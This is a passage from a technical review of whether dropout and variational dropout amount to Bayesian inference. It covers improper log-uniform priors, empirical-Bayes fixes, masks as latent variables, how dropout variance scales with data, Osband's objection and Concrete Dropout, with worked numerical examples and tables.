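The improper posterior undermines the Bayesian part of this explanation, but the penalty can still produce sparsity. In the linear model with 100 observations and noise variance 1, the least-squares estimate of the weight has a standard error of 0.1. If the estimate is 3, the optimal α is about 0.0011, which gives the weight a standard deviation of 0.10, about the same as under a flat prior. If the estimate is within one standard error of zero, the objective is best in the limit of infinite α, with m and σ both going to zero. The method then drops the weight and treats it as certain to be zero, although a flat prior would still give it a standard deviation of 0.10.

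Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani suggested in an earlier workshop paper, *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017), that training m and σ directly accounts for part of the sparsity. A weight can then reach m = 0 while σ is still positive, which is impossible when σ² is defined as αm². This can only be part of the explanation, because Molchanov and colleagues also obtained sparse networks with the original parameters once they removed the cap, although training converged more slowly and left more weights in the network.

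The early compression figures did not carry over consistently to larger networks. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, compared variational dropout with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, as part of more than 4,000 experiments. On a Transformer for translation, magnitude pruning was better when 80% or more of the weights were removed, and it trained 1.65 times faster. On the image classifier ResNet-50, variational dropout kept accuracy above 70% with under 4% of the parameters, compared with 76.7% for the full network. But variational dropout more than doubled memory use, and a tuned version of magnitude pruning beat it at all but the highest sparsity levels.

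### Replies and replacement priors

Two of the authors of the sparsification paper replied directly to Hron and colleagues. Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018), in *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and choose its variance to maximise the ELBO. The best variance is m² + σ², and substituting it into the KL divergence gives

KL(q‖prior) = ½ log(1 + 1/α)

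For fixed α this is constant in m, so Gaussian dropout without weight decay maximises a genuine lower bound on the log evidence of a model with a proper prior. The log-uniform prior is therefore unnecessary if the prior may adapt during training. The two penalties are also similar when α varies:

| Noise variance α | Matching keep probability p | Log-uniform penalty (nats above its limit at infinite α) | Fitted Gaussian prior (nats) |
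|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.93 | 2.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For large α both penalties approach 1/(2α), so in the linear model both lead to dropping weights within one standard error of zero. Kharitonov and colleagues also report similar errors and compression with the two priors in experiments. The fitted prior gave compression factors of 132 on LeNet-5 and 34 on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 136 and 38 for the log-uniform prior. They multiplied both penalties by 0.05 on CIFAR-10 to prevent underfitting, so those runs compare the penalties but do not maximise either ELBO.

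The repair chooses the prior from the data, which is known as empirical Bayes. Molchanov and colleagues had listed avoiding this as an advantage of their method, because it can overfit. Here it adds one adjustable prior variance for every weight, so a higher ELBO need not mean a better q. When the method drops a weight, that weight's prior variance also goes to zero, so the prior fitted to the data puts all its probability on zero.

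Liu, Dong and colleagues (2018) reach the same penalty in *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* by putting a uniform prior on each variance, and they describe this approach as a full Bayesian justification. Their complete prior is proper. But their q puts all its mass on a single value of the variance, while the prior on the variance is continuous, so the KL divergence is infinite, as it is for Bernoulli masks. The finite value they give, the log of the width of the uniform prior, is in fact the quasi-KL divergence.

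In *Neural Variational Dropout Processes*, Jeon, Park and Kim (2025) treat the objection to the log-uniform prior as settled and replace the prior in a method for learning new tasks from a few examples. They condition q on a few examples from a task, and their prior is the same kind of dropout distribution conditioned on all of the task's data. The trained weights again cancel from the KL term, but a distribution that depends on the data is not a prior in the sense of Bayes' rule.

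*Neural Feature Governance* (2026) objects that variational dropout, when used for pruning, gives only approximate zeros and that there is no principled way to turn its dropout rates into the probability that a unit belongs in the network. A spike-and-slab prior provides such a probability, because it gives each weight a positive chance of being exactly zero and spreads the remaining mass over a continuous distribution. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) cite Hron and colleagues' result as a problem that cannot be remedied and propose proper continuous priors related to the horseshoe. Like the log-uniform density, the horseshoe density rises to infinity at zero, but slowly enough for its total mass to be finite. The paper reports competitive predictions with substantially fewer effective parameters, most clearly on fairly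 small datasets with correlated inputs.

Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, sample from the posterior under a spike-and-slab prior instead of using variational inference. Their sampler is a random process that can hold weights at exactly zero for a while before releasing them. The samples converge to the true posterior if certain numerically computed bounds hold, and the resulting sparse networks can be more robust to noisy inputs than dense ones.

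## Treating the masks as the random variables instead of the weights

The infinite KL divergence and the improper prior both arise because the argument treats the weights as random. One can instead treat the trained weights as ordinary parameters and the masks as the random variables. Dropout training then maximises a lower bound on a log evidence, with no need for narrow normals, a grid or the quasi-KL divergence. But this is the log evidence of a different model, in which the trained weights have no posterior distribution.

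### A bound from Jensen's inequality

Write θ for all the trained weights together and z for all the mask entries. The masks follow a fixed distribution p(z), in which each Bernoulli entry is 1 with probability p. For a given θ, the evidence for the outputs Y given the inputs X is the likelihood averaged over masks:

p(Y|X,θ) = average over z of p(Y|X,z,θ)

The mask is a latent variable, meaning a random quantity in the model that nobody observes. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, so

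log p(Y|X,θ) ≥ average over z of log p(Y|X,z,θ)

Dropout without weight decay maximises the right-hand side, which is also an ELBO of the usual form, except that q now approximates the posterior over masks. Dropout sets q(z) equal to the prior p(z), so the KL term is zero.

For example, take one observation with y = 1 and x = 1, a single weight θ = 1, p = 0.5 and noise of variance 1. The log-likelihood is −0.919 if the mask keeps the unit and −1.419 if it drops it. The bound is their average, −1.169, and the log evidence is −1.138. The estimate from a single mask that keeps the unit is above the log evidence, as can happen with any stochastic bound.

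Wang and Manning's 2013 bound already treated the masks as the random variables, and Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization*, proved it for networks with any number of layers. Recent papers still tend to treat the weights as the random variables. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) presents as established that training with dropout and L2 regularisation "implicitly optimizes the ELBO", where q is a distribution over weight matrices.

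The bound holds for any shape of mask distribution, including Gaussian masks on units or on single weights. The logarithm that prevented the match with L2 does not appear, because the entropy of z does not depend on θ. The bound also holds when only some layers have masks.

### Weight decay as a prior on a point estimate

Weight decay enters separately, as a Gaussian prior on θ. Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018), in *Pushing the bounds of dropout*, add the log prior to both sides of the bound and obtain

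log p(θ|X,Y) ≥ average over z of log p(Y|X,z,θ) + log p(θ) − constant

Dropout with L2 therefore maximises a lower bound on the log posterior density of θ, which makes it approximate MAP estimation. Melis and colleagues chose this derivation to avoid the question of whether variational inference over the weights makes sense for dropout.

The prior applies to θ whether or not the mask keeps a unit, so the coefficient is λ = l²/(2Nτ), without the factor p in Gal and Ghahramani's formula. With N = 1,000, l = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the implied precision is 5 at any keep probability. Under the weight interpretation, it is 4.5 at p = 0.9 and 2.5 at p = 0.5. The same training run at p = 0.5 therefore implies a noise variance of 0.2 if the masks are treated as random and 0.4 if the weights are.

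If λ is zero, the prior on θ is flat and training is approximate maximum likelihood. Hron and colleagues discuss this case for Gaussian masks that multiply whole rows. They accept that the ELBO then gives a valid posterior approximation for the mask entries, but warn that θ may overfit significantly, because it contains all the network's weights and nothing regularises them. The mask noise provides some protection. In the one-weight example, least squares without a mask predicts 1, while the best θ under dropout, also 1, gives an average prediction of 0.5. The bound does not penalise extra parameters in θ, so how far the noise protects a large network is an empirical question.

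Choosing l by maximising the penalised objective fails here too. In the one-weight example with l = 1,000 and θ = 0, the objective is 4.57 because the prior density at zero is so high, while the log evidence, now averaged over θ as well as the mask, is −1.42. The objective can exceed the log evidence because the bound is on the posterior density at one value of θ, which can be arbitrarily large.

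### One mask for the dataset or one per example

The model must also specify how many masks there are. In *A Bayesian encourages dropout* (Maeda, 2014), a single unknown mask applies to the whole dataset, and inferring it is a way to select input features or hidden units. Ma and colleagues instead give each example its own mask. Jensen's inequality gives the same bound for both models, because the average of a sum of log-likelihoods does not depend on whether its terms share a mask.

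Suppose the earlier example has two identical observations, both with x = 1 and y = 1.

| | One shared mask | A fresh mask per observation |
|---|---|---|
| Log evidence | −2.218 | −2.276 |
| Dropout objective | −2.338 | −2.338 |
| Probability that the mask keeps the unit for a new observation | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The shared-mask and per-example-mask models have different evidence but the same training objective, so we cannot tell from training whether the masks represent uncertainty about the model or noise in each observation. Drawing a new mask for every example is compatible with both models, because it is also a valid way to estimate the shared-mask model's objective.

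The last row of the table shows a problem for MC dropout, even with θ fixed. If each observation has its own mask, the training masks carry no information about a new observation's mask, so averaging over new masks gives exactly the model's prediction. But the spread across masks is then part of the observation noise, which more data would not reduce. If all observations share one mask, the spread does represent uncertainty about which thinned network is right. But the two observations have raised the probability that the unit is in use from 0.5 to 0.73, and MC dropout still samples it at 0.5, so it gets the model uncertainty wrong.

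This difference affects joint predictions but not predictions for single inputs. With masks drawn from their prior, a new output at x = 1 has mean 0.5 and variance 1.25 under both models. The mean of 100 such outputs has a standard deviation of 0.51 if they share a mask and 0.11 if they do not. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) builds a general framework on this distinction. Its networks take an extra random input. When several predictions share one value of this input, integrating over it gives a joint distribution that differs from the product of the separate ones. Dropout works this way only if the software reuses one mask across all the inputs in a joint prediction.

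The same question arises for recurrent networks. Gal and Ghahramani's version uses the same mask at every time step, and many authors regard this sharing as the defining feature of "variational dropout". Melis and colleagues show that separate masks also fit a variational derivation, even when the weights are treated as random. Each of the T steps then has its own weights and its own KL term, so the total KL penalty is T times larger but still amounts to weight decay.

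Melis and colleagues found little difference in practice between shared and separate masks. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the next word better, on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection. Their smaller network scored 57.5 with shared masks and 58.6 with separate ones, and their larger network scored 56.0 and 56.9 respectively. Gal and Ghahramani's results had indicated an advantage of about 15 points for sharing. Melis and colleagues tuned both versions extensively, so their smaller gap is probably the better guide for this type of network.

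### Tightening the bound

Averaging likelihoods over several masks before taking the log gives a tighter bound. *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Noise* (2017) treats ordinary dropout as the special case of one mask per training example and shows that more masks improve the bound. With two masks, the bound in the single-observation example rises from −1.169 to −1.153, halving its distance from the log evidence.

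Using more than one mask also gives the two models different bounds. For the two identical observations, the two-mask bound is −2.278 if the observations share masks and −2.307 if each has its own pair. Someone who averages likelihoods over several masks for each example is therefore fitting the per-example model, even if they didn't intend to.

A tighter bound is only an improvement if the evidence is the right target. Suppose a network has two equally likely masks and training must choose between two settings of θ. Under the first setting, the data have likelihood 0.5 with one mask and 0.0001 with the other. Under the second, the likelihood is 0.1 with either mask. The evidence is 0.25 for the first setting and 0.1 for the second, so maximising the evidence selects the first. Dropout maximises the average log-likelihood, which is −4.95 for the first setting and −2.30 for the second, so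 it selects the second, which works under both masks.

Herlau, Mørup and Schmidt (2015), in *Bayesian Dropout*, regard this robustness as the purpose of dropout. They argue that a standard Bayesian model with a mask for each observation does something very different, because it infers which weights to remove to explain that observation and lets each thinned network adapt to the data in its own way. They therefore impose a separate constraint, that the distribution of the masks given θ must not depend on the data. Under this constraint, a maximum-entropy argument leads to

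p(θ|data) ∝ p(θ) × exp(average over z of log p(Y|X,z,θ))

The dropout objective with L2 is the log of the right-hand side, so in this framework it is the exact target rather than a lower bound on it. Herlau and colleagues also obtain a whole distribution over θ, whereas ordinary dropout training finds only its peak. But their update is no longer Bayes' rule applied to a model of masks and data, and reduces to Bayes' rule only when the masks have no effect.

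If robustness to every mask were all that mattered, a tighter bound should make predictions worse. Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth (2018) tested a tighter bound on seven small regression datasets in *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*. On six of them, it gave better test log-likelihoods than Gal and Ghahramani had reported. The largest gain was from −1.72 to −1.34, on a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings. But the networks dropped only 0.5% of their units on that dataset, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that the ten masks in each step mostly received nearly equal weights, as they would under the ordinary bound. Some of the gain may therefore come from using ten masks per step, or from other differences in training.

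### Many models under one bound

The ambiguity covers how the masks' predictions are combined as well as the number of masks. Melis and colleagues prove that the dropout objective is a lower bound for a family of classifiers that combine these predictions in different ways. For example, if two equally likely masks give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average log-probability is −0.399. The arithmetic mean, which MC dropout uses, gives the correct class 0.70, with a log of −0.357. The geometric mean, rescaled so that the two classes add up to 1, gives 0.75, with a log of −0.288. Both logs are higher than the dropout objective, so training with that objective does not determine which mean to use for prediction.

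Reducing the variation between masks at prediction time tends to tighten the bound, and without any variation there is no gap. Melis and colleagues conclude that dropout trains a deterministic network "first and foremost" and that turning the masks off is the closest match to the true objective. In the one-observation regression example, halving the weight and removing the mask gives a log-likelihood of −1.044, better than the −1.138 from averaging over masks. The argument is less secure for deep networks, where removing the masks also shifts the average prediction. Melis and colleagues don't solve this problem and rely on experiments. On the Penn Treebank training set, the loss fell steadily as they lowered the drop rate of a trained network, from 2.878 at the full rate to 2.731 with no dropout.

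Before any tuning of the temperature, a single number that flattens or sharpens all the output probabilities, averaging over masks improved predictions on new text. Validation perplexity was 60.9 with the masks off and 58.5 with arithmetic averaging. But Melis and colleagues suspected that averaging merely smooths the predicted probabilities, which protects against large losses on rare words. They tested this by tuning the temperature, which lowered perplexity to 57.5 with the masks off but only to 58.4 with averaging. The best setting did average over masks, at 80% of the training drop rate, but its perplexity of 57.1 was only slightly lower. Better predictions from MC dropout are therefore weak evidence that the masks capture uncertainty about the model, since tuning one number on validation data gave most of the same benefit.

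### What the data do not teach

Setting q(z) equal to the prior makes the KL term vanish, but the network then learns nothing about the masks. The gap in Jensen's inequality is the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior over masks. For the two observations with a shared mask, this gap is 0.12, which measures the information in the data about the unit that dropout does not use.

The trained weights also lose their uncertainty. If the unit is certain to be in use and l = 1, the posterior standard deviation of θ after one observation is 0.71. A point estimate sets this to zero, and the masks were not fitted to compensate for the lost uncertainty.

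Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) base their alternative interpretation on these two losses in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, a paper that also tests dropout against exact posteriors. In their view, MC dropout changes the original Bayesian model by attaching an on/off variable to every weight, which amounts to a prior that favours sparse networks. It then approximates the posterior of the changed model by

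q(θ,z) = (all mass on one value of θ) × p(z)

They call this a naive approximation because it uses only a mode for θ and samples z from its prior instead of fitting a keep probability to each weight. Their version gives every weight its own mask variable, so strictly it describes dropconnect, but the same formula covers dropout if the weights in a row share one mask variable.

In 2014, Maeda proposed fitting the mask distribution by training the keep probabilities together with θ, to tighten the bound. He tested this on a logistic regression with 2,000 training examples and 1,000 inputs, of which only 100 carried information about the label, each of them weakly. When all inputs shared one drop rate, training reduced it to zero, and the result was almost the same as maximum likelihood. When each input had its own rate, training gave the informative inputs selectively low drop rates, and test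 accuracy moved closer to the theoretical limit. A fixed drop rate of 0.5 was only slightly better than maximum likelihood. This is a simple artificial problem designed for feature selection, but it shows that the posterior over masks can contain useful information that ordinary dropout discards.

### Priors that switch weights off

In the changed model, a normally distributed weight multiplied by a Bernoulli mask entry has a spike-and-slab prior, with probability 1 − p of being exactly zero.

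Nalisnick and colleagues generalise this to other masks. A normal variable multiplied by an independent random scale follows a Gaussian scale mixture, and different distributions for the scale give well-known shrinkage priors, which pull unneeded weights strongly towards zero. For example, a half-Cauchy mask gives the horseshoe prior and a Rayleigh mask gives the Laplace prior. A unit mask applies one scale to a whole row of weights, which is the structure of automatic relevance determination that dropconnect removes. The equivalence between masks and priors is exact for any non-linearity because it only moves the mask between units and weights, as in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation.

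However, only the prior is exact. Dropout training still uses Jensen's inequality and a point estimate, and the point estimate depends on keeping θ and z separate. If the same model is written in terms of the product w = zθ, the prior has a spike of infinite density at w = 0, so maximising the posterior density gives w = 0 whatever the data. Nalisnick and colleagues found a related problem when they moved the masks from the likelihood to the prior, because the penalty then contains the average of 1/z², which is undefined if a mask entry can be zero.

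Separating the prior from the approximation lets one keep the prior and look for a better posterior. Nalisnick and colleagues fitted normal distributions to the weights and used point estimates for the scales. Across the seven regression datasets, their networks with one scale per row had an average rank of 3.0 for prediction error (1 is best), against 4.4 for dropout. The ranks varied a lot between datasets, and only the new networks had skip connections, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better inference.

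Gal had also connected dropout with this prior, but kept the weights as the random variables. *Deep Insights* places a spike-and-slab prior on each row and derives the best q under which the rows are independent. This q is the prior multiplied by a term from the likelihood, and Gal approximates that term with a normal distribution of mean m and variance σ². The resulting q has a spike at zero and a normal component near m, which resembles dropout's two points when σ is small.

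The probabilities of the two components do not resemble dropout's, though, because they depend on the data through m and σ. For a row with a single weight, a prior drop probability of 0.5, l = 1 and σ = 0.1, Gal's formula gives these values:

| Fitted mean m | Drop probability under q |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.00004 |

Dropout would use the same drop probability in all four cases. Gal writes that the drop probability tends to 1 as σ shrinks, but for any fixed nonzero m the formula gives a limit of 0. If the data determine a weight very precisely and its value is not zero, there is no reason to drop it. For a fixed prior, this q therefore does not converge to two sharp points with a fixed drop probability.

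The original KL divergence is also infinite under the spike-and-slab prior. The spike gives positive probability to a row of zeros, one of dropout's two points, but the slab gives zero probability to the other point, m. Gal suggests that searching over drop rates partly imitates the data-dependent probabilities. But he also notes that under this prior the rate depends on a model setting, so changing that setting changes the evidence that the objective bounds.

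## The dropout rate and the amount of data

As the amount of data grows, a model's posterior should narrow around the weights that fit. The width of dropout's q depends only on the trained weights and the keep probability p, so the number of training examples N can affect it only through them. Linear regression shows how much this matters, because both the exact posterior and the best dropout approximation have formulas.

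### Linear regression solved both ways

Gal works through this case in *Deep Insights*. The inputs form a matrix X with one row per observation, and the outputs form a column Y. The noise has variance 1 and each weight has a standard normal prior. The exact posterior is then normal, with

mean = (XᵀX + I)⁻¹XᵀY  and  covariance = (XᵀX + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The covariance depends on the inputs but not on the outputs.

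For dropout, averaging the squared error over the Bernoulli masks, adding the KL term without its constant and doubling everything gives the loss

‖Y − pXm‖² + p(1−p) mᵀdiag(XᵀX)m + p mᵀm − 2Q H(p)

Here Q is the number of weights, and diag(XᵀX) keeps only the diagonal of XᵀX, which holds the sum of squares of each input. The first term measures how well the average prediction fits, and the second is the variance that the masks add to the predictions. The third is the L2 penalty, and the fourth is the entropy of the masks, which matters only if p can change. For fixed p, the best trained weights are

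m = (p XᵀX + (1−p) diag(XᵀX) + I)⁻¹XᵀY

This differs from the exact posterior mean only in the off-diagonal entries of XᵀX, which dropout multiplies by p. Those entries measure how much the inputs overlap, so dropout makes the regression less sensitive to inputs that nearly duplicate each other.

In the simplest case there is one weight and x = 1 in every observation, so the model just estimates the mean of the data. If the observations average ȳ, then m = Nȳ/(N+1). The exact posterior variance is 1/(N+1), while the variance under q is p(1−p)m². For ȳ = 2 and p = 0.9:

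| Observations N | Exact posterior variance | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.298 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.353 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.359 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.360 |

Dropout's variance rises slightly with N because the prior shrinks the trained weight less. At N = 1,000, q puts probability 0.9 on 1.998 and 0.1 on zero, and zero is 63 posterior standard deviations from the exact mean. The average prediction is 1.80, about 10% too low.

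Dropout's variance depends on the observations' mean, ȳ, and hardly at all on N, while the exact variance shrinks as N grows, whatever ȳ is. If ȳ is 0 instead of 2, the trained weight is zero and so is dropout's variance at every N, although the exact variance after one observation is 0.5. If ȳ is 20, dropout's variance at N = 1,000 is about 36, while the exact variance is still 0.001.

Gal had the same problem with real networks, which he describes in *Uncertainty Quality*, another chapter of his thesis. The networks took a single number as input. Masking that input at p = 0.5 made half the sampled functions identically zero, so he left the input layer unmasked.

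### Adaptive L2 regularisation

The term p(1−p)mᵀdiag(XᵀX)m had a non-Bayesian explanation before 2015. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that for linear regression dropout is a form of ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty, after scaling every input to the same sum of squares. In terms of the average weights β = pm, the penalty is

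α βᵀdiag(XᵀX)β,  where α = (1−p)/p

For one weight with x = 1, N = 1,000 and p = 0.9, the dropout penalty is 111β², about a hundred times larger than the Gaussian prior's penalty of 1.1β². As data accumulate, the prior's share of the loss becomes negligible, but the dropout penalty's share does not, because the penalty grows at the same rate as the squared error. With uncorrelated inputs and little weight decay, dropout multiplies every least-squares weight by p, regardless of the number of observations.

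In logistic regression, the penalty also depends on how confident the model is. Wager and colleagues approximate it as

(α/2) Σ π(1−π) Σ x²β²

where the outer sum runs over examples, π is the predicted probability for each, and the inner sum runs over inputs. An example contributes little when the model is confident, since π(1−π) is 0.25 at π = 0.5 and 0.01 at π = 0.99. An input adds nothing to the penalty for examples in which it is zero. A rare input can therefore have a large weight at little cost if it gives confident predictions whenever it is active.

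Wager and colleagues tested this with 50 useful inputs, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless inputs that were always active. After training on 75 examples, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test cases in which some useful inputs were active, compared with 66% for ordinary L2. *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (Kimura and Hino, 2022) also concludes that dropout amounts to a penalty that depends on the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine each weight.

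Baldi and Sadowski reached a similar result in 2013. According to Maeda's summary, they found that dropout adds an input-dependent penalty to the loss of the averaged network, and that this penalty is strongest at a drop rate of 0.5. The maximum at 0.5 holds for the trained weights m, because p(1−p) peaks there. For the average weights β, the penalty keeps growing as p falls, because α grows.

Gal credits this earlier work but treats the term as part of the likelihood. Both readings use the same algebra and predict the same trained weights. The regularisation reading explains why dropout improves accuracy, but it gives no reason to interpret the variance between masks as uncertainty.

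### Osband's objection

Ian Osband argued in a 2016 workshop paper that dropout's spread is a poor substitute for a posterior. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) states the point as a lemma. If training minimises the average loss plus a fixed penalty, copying every example the same number of times doesn't change the loss, so it doesn't change the trained weights or the dropout distribution either. The distribution therefore can't be used to tell whether the network saw a dataset once or a thousand times.

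The lemma does not strictly apply to Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, in which λ shrinks as 1/N. But shrinking λ does not help, because it makes dropout's variance slightly larger, as the table shows.

Their second argument uses a linear network that adds up d masked units to estimate a mean. If the average output is μ, its standard deviation across masks is

μ √((1−p)/(dp))

for any dataset and any amount of weight decay. (The published formula for the trained weight has λ/d where it should have λ/p, but the weight cancels from this ratio.) Collecting more data cannot make the spread small relative to the mean.

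This is harmful when a system uses its uncertainty to decide what to try next. Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of beliefs at random and takes the action that looks best under them. Osband and colleagues consider a choice between two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. With a good approximate posterior, the system picks the worse machine less and less often. With dropout, the mask always has some chance of removing every unit behind the better machine's estimate, so the losses grow in proportion to the number of plays. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound on that chance is tiny for large d, but the actual error rate can be high. For example, with payout rates of 50% and 60%, ten units per estimate and p = 0.5, the system picks the worse machine on about 36% of plays, however long it has been playing.

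Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, checked the formula by training linear networks of 500 units on two datasets, each with 3,200 numbers and a mean of 10. The standard deviation was 1 in one dataset and 10 in the other. The table adds the variance of the estimated mean under a flat prior, which is the noise variance divided by 3,200.

| Keep probability | Data standard deviation | Predicted dropout variance | Measured dropout variance | Flat-prior posterior variance |
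|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

The posterior variance should be 100 times larger for the noisier data, but the measured dropout variance was only 16% to 31% larger. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the gaps between prediction and measurement to sampling noise, which is unlikely because they used a million forward passes. Unequal weights are a better explanation, since the formula assumes that all 500 weights converge to the same value, and any differences among them add variance.

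Verdoja and Kyrki also trained a small non-linear network on noisy data whose true function is the constant 0.5. When the last layer had a bias, training set that bias to 0.5 and the network's weights to zero, and the predictions showed no spread. Without the bias, the same data produced a spread that grew with the dropout rate. The uncertainty estimate therefore depended on whether the bias or the weights represented the constant. They suggest restricting dropout to inner layers when outputs vary widely, since later non-linear layers can weaken the link between the size of an output and its spread.

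The spread does not always follow the dropout rate so closely. On the carbon dioxide data, Gal compared tanh networks with drop rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The spread was wider at 0.2 early in training, but by the end the two were almost indistinguishable. Training can change the weights enough to offset a different rate, at least in a deep network, but that doesn't make the spread shrink with more data.

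How much this flaw matters depends on the use. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that MC dropout's estimates of mutual information, a measure of how much the model would learn from a new label, were compressed into a narrow range. Such estimates may be good enough for picking the most informative example, which only needs a ranking, but they were not good enough for a sampling scheme that used the values themselves.

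### Letting the data choose p

The standard reply is that p should not be fixed. If p is a parameter of q, like the trained weights, it should also be trained to maximise the ELBO. Gal shows that in linear regression this optimal p tends to 1 as N grows. He substitutes the best m into the loss and divides by N, which makes the entropy term vanish as N grows. For the one-weight example with ȳ = 2, the remaining loss is 5 − 4p, which is lowest at p = 1. In the general proof, any p below 1 likewise raises the loss, because it adds a positive term to the matrix inverted in the solution. In the limit, q becomes a single point, as the exact posterior does.

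But the limit leaves open how fast q narrows. For one weight, setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

log(p/(1−p)) = N²ȳ²/(2(N+1))

The right-hand side is the log of the ratio of the exact posterior density at m to its density at zero. The best q is therefore the posterior restricted to those two points. With ȳ = 2, the optimal p is 0.73 after one observation. After ten observations, p is so close to 1 that dropout's variance is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, while the exact posterior variance is 0.091.

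Matching the exact variance at N = 1,000 would require a drop rate of about 0.00025, but the optimal drop rate is about e⁻¹⁹⁹⁸. The KL divergence heavily penalises putting mass at zero, because zero is extremely improbable under the posterior. In this one-weight model, the variance under the optimised q is at most 45% of the exact variance for any N and ȳ. Fixing p at 0.9 instead makes the variance far too large once there is plenty of data.

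Larger models behave differently because each mask entry adds its own entropy term, which rewards values of p near 0.5. Suppose the model has 100 identical inputs, all equal to 1, with separate masks but a shared p. It still estimates a single mean, now as a sum of 100 weights. With ȳ = 2, the best p and the resulting variance of the prediction are:

| Observations N | Optimal p | Dropout variance | Exact variance |
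|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.502 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.518 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.624 | 0.024 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.915 | 0.0037 | 0.00010 |
| 100,000 | 0.999999998 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00001 |

The spread falls steadily with N, which answers Osband's objection as literally stated, but it does not follow the exact posterior. It starts too narrow, then becomes too wide by a factor of up to about 40 in variance, and finally collapses. Osband and colleagues anticipate this reply in a footnote, where they accept that learning the rate improves the variational approximation asymptotically but note that there is no guarantee of how fast it converges or how close it is to exact inference.

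### Concrete Dropout

Searching over p by training many networks is slow, and impractical when each layer has its own rate or when data keep arriving. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) made p trainable by gradient descent in *Concrete Dropout*. They describe a fixed p as a degeneracy of the model, because a network can then reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it needs to fit the data. This is close to Osband's point, and they thank him for the discussions that led to the work.

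The obstacle is that a Bernoulli mask entry is either 0 or 1. A small change in p usually leaves every entry unchanged, so the loss on a given mask has no useful derivative in p. General-purpose gradient estimators for such cases exist, and Maeda's 2014 algorithm used one, but Gal and colleagues found it too noisy for networks. They replaced each mask entry with a smooth function of p and a uniform random number u between 0 and 1:

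mask entry = sigmoid( [log(p/(1−p)) + log(u/(1−u))] / t )

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the temperature t, which they set to 0.1, controls how sharply it does so. At p = 0.9, a draw of u = 0.5 gives an entry of almost exactly 1, and u = 0.05 gives 0.0006. Only about 4% of draws give an entry between 0.1 and 0.9. Since u does not depend on p, gradient descent can use the formula's derivative with respect to p.

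For each layer, the training loss also includes the KL term

(1/N) × [(p l²/2)‖M‖² − K H(p)]

where M holds the trained weights and K is the number of units that the layer masks. Ordinary dropout code leaves out the entropy term, which is harmless for fixed p. When p is trainable, leaving it out removes the only reward for keeping any randomness, and in the one-weight example p would then go to 1 at every N. The division by N weakens this reward as data accumulate, and a larger K strengthens it.

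Gal and colleagues tested the method on data from the line y = 2x + 8 with noise of standard deviation 1, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned drop rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 points, and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000 points. The version of the experiment in Gal's thesis gives 0.1 to 0.2, with the first layer near zero throughout. The estimated noise approached its true value of 1.

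The model's uncertainty about the function also fell, but only from a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 to roughly 0.6, as plotted in the thesis. Someone who knew that the function was a line could estimate it from 10,000 points with a typical error of 0.014. A flexible network should be less certain than that, but 0.6 is still very large for so many observations of a function with one input. The network is probably in the same regime as the middle rows of the last table, where the entropy of many masks keeps p too low.

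In other experiments the learned rates roughly matched the best hand-tuned ones:

- On MNIST, learned rates gave 98.6% accuracy, the same as hand-tuned dropout. The drop rates in the first two layers fell to zero as the training set grew, and in later layers they rose with the size of the network.
- On CamVid, a road-scene dataset in which the network labels every pixel, the score for overlap with the correct regions was 67.4, compared with 67.2 for a hand-tuned rate and 65.8 without dropout. The predicted probabilities also matched the observed frequencies better.
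- On nine small regression datasets, learned rates gave a better test log-likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on four and a worse one on five. This was after a final step that refitted the noise precision τ. Before that step, they were better on only one.
- In a simulated task of balancing a pendulum on a cart, learned rates matched the reward of a fixed drop rate of 0.1. The rates fell as the system collected data, and so did its uncertainty about the cart's behaviour.

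The main practical gain is that one training run replaces a search over dropout rates. It is less certain that the learned rates maximise the ELBO for the CamVid network. The paper gives the coefficient of that network's entropy term as 0.01 times the total number of pixels in the training data, but in the derivation the coefficient shrinks as the data grow. The stated coefficient may be a misprint. If it is not, the experiment used a different objective from the one derived.

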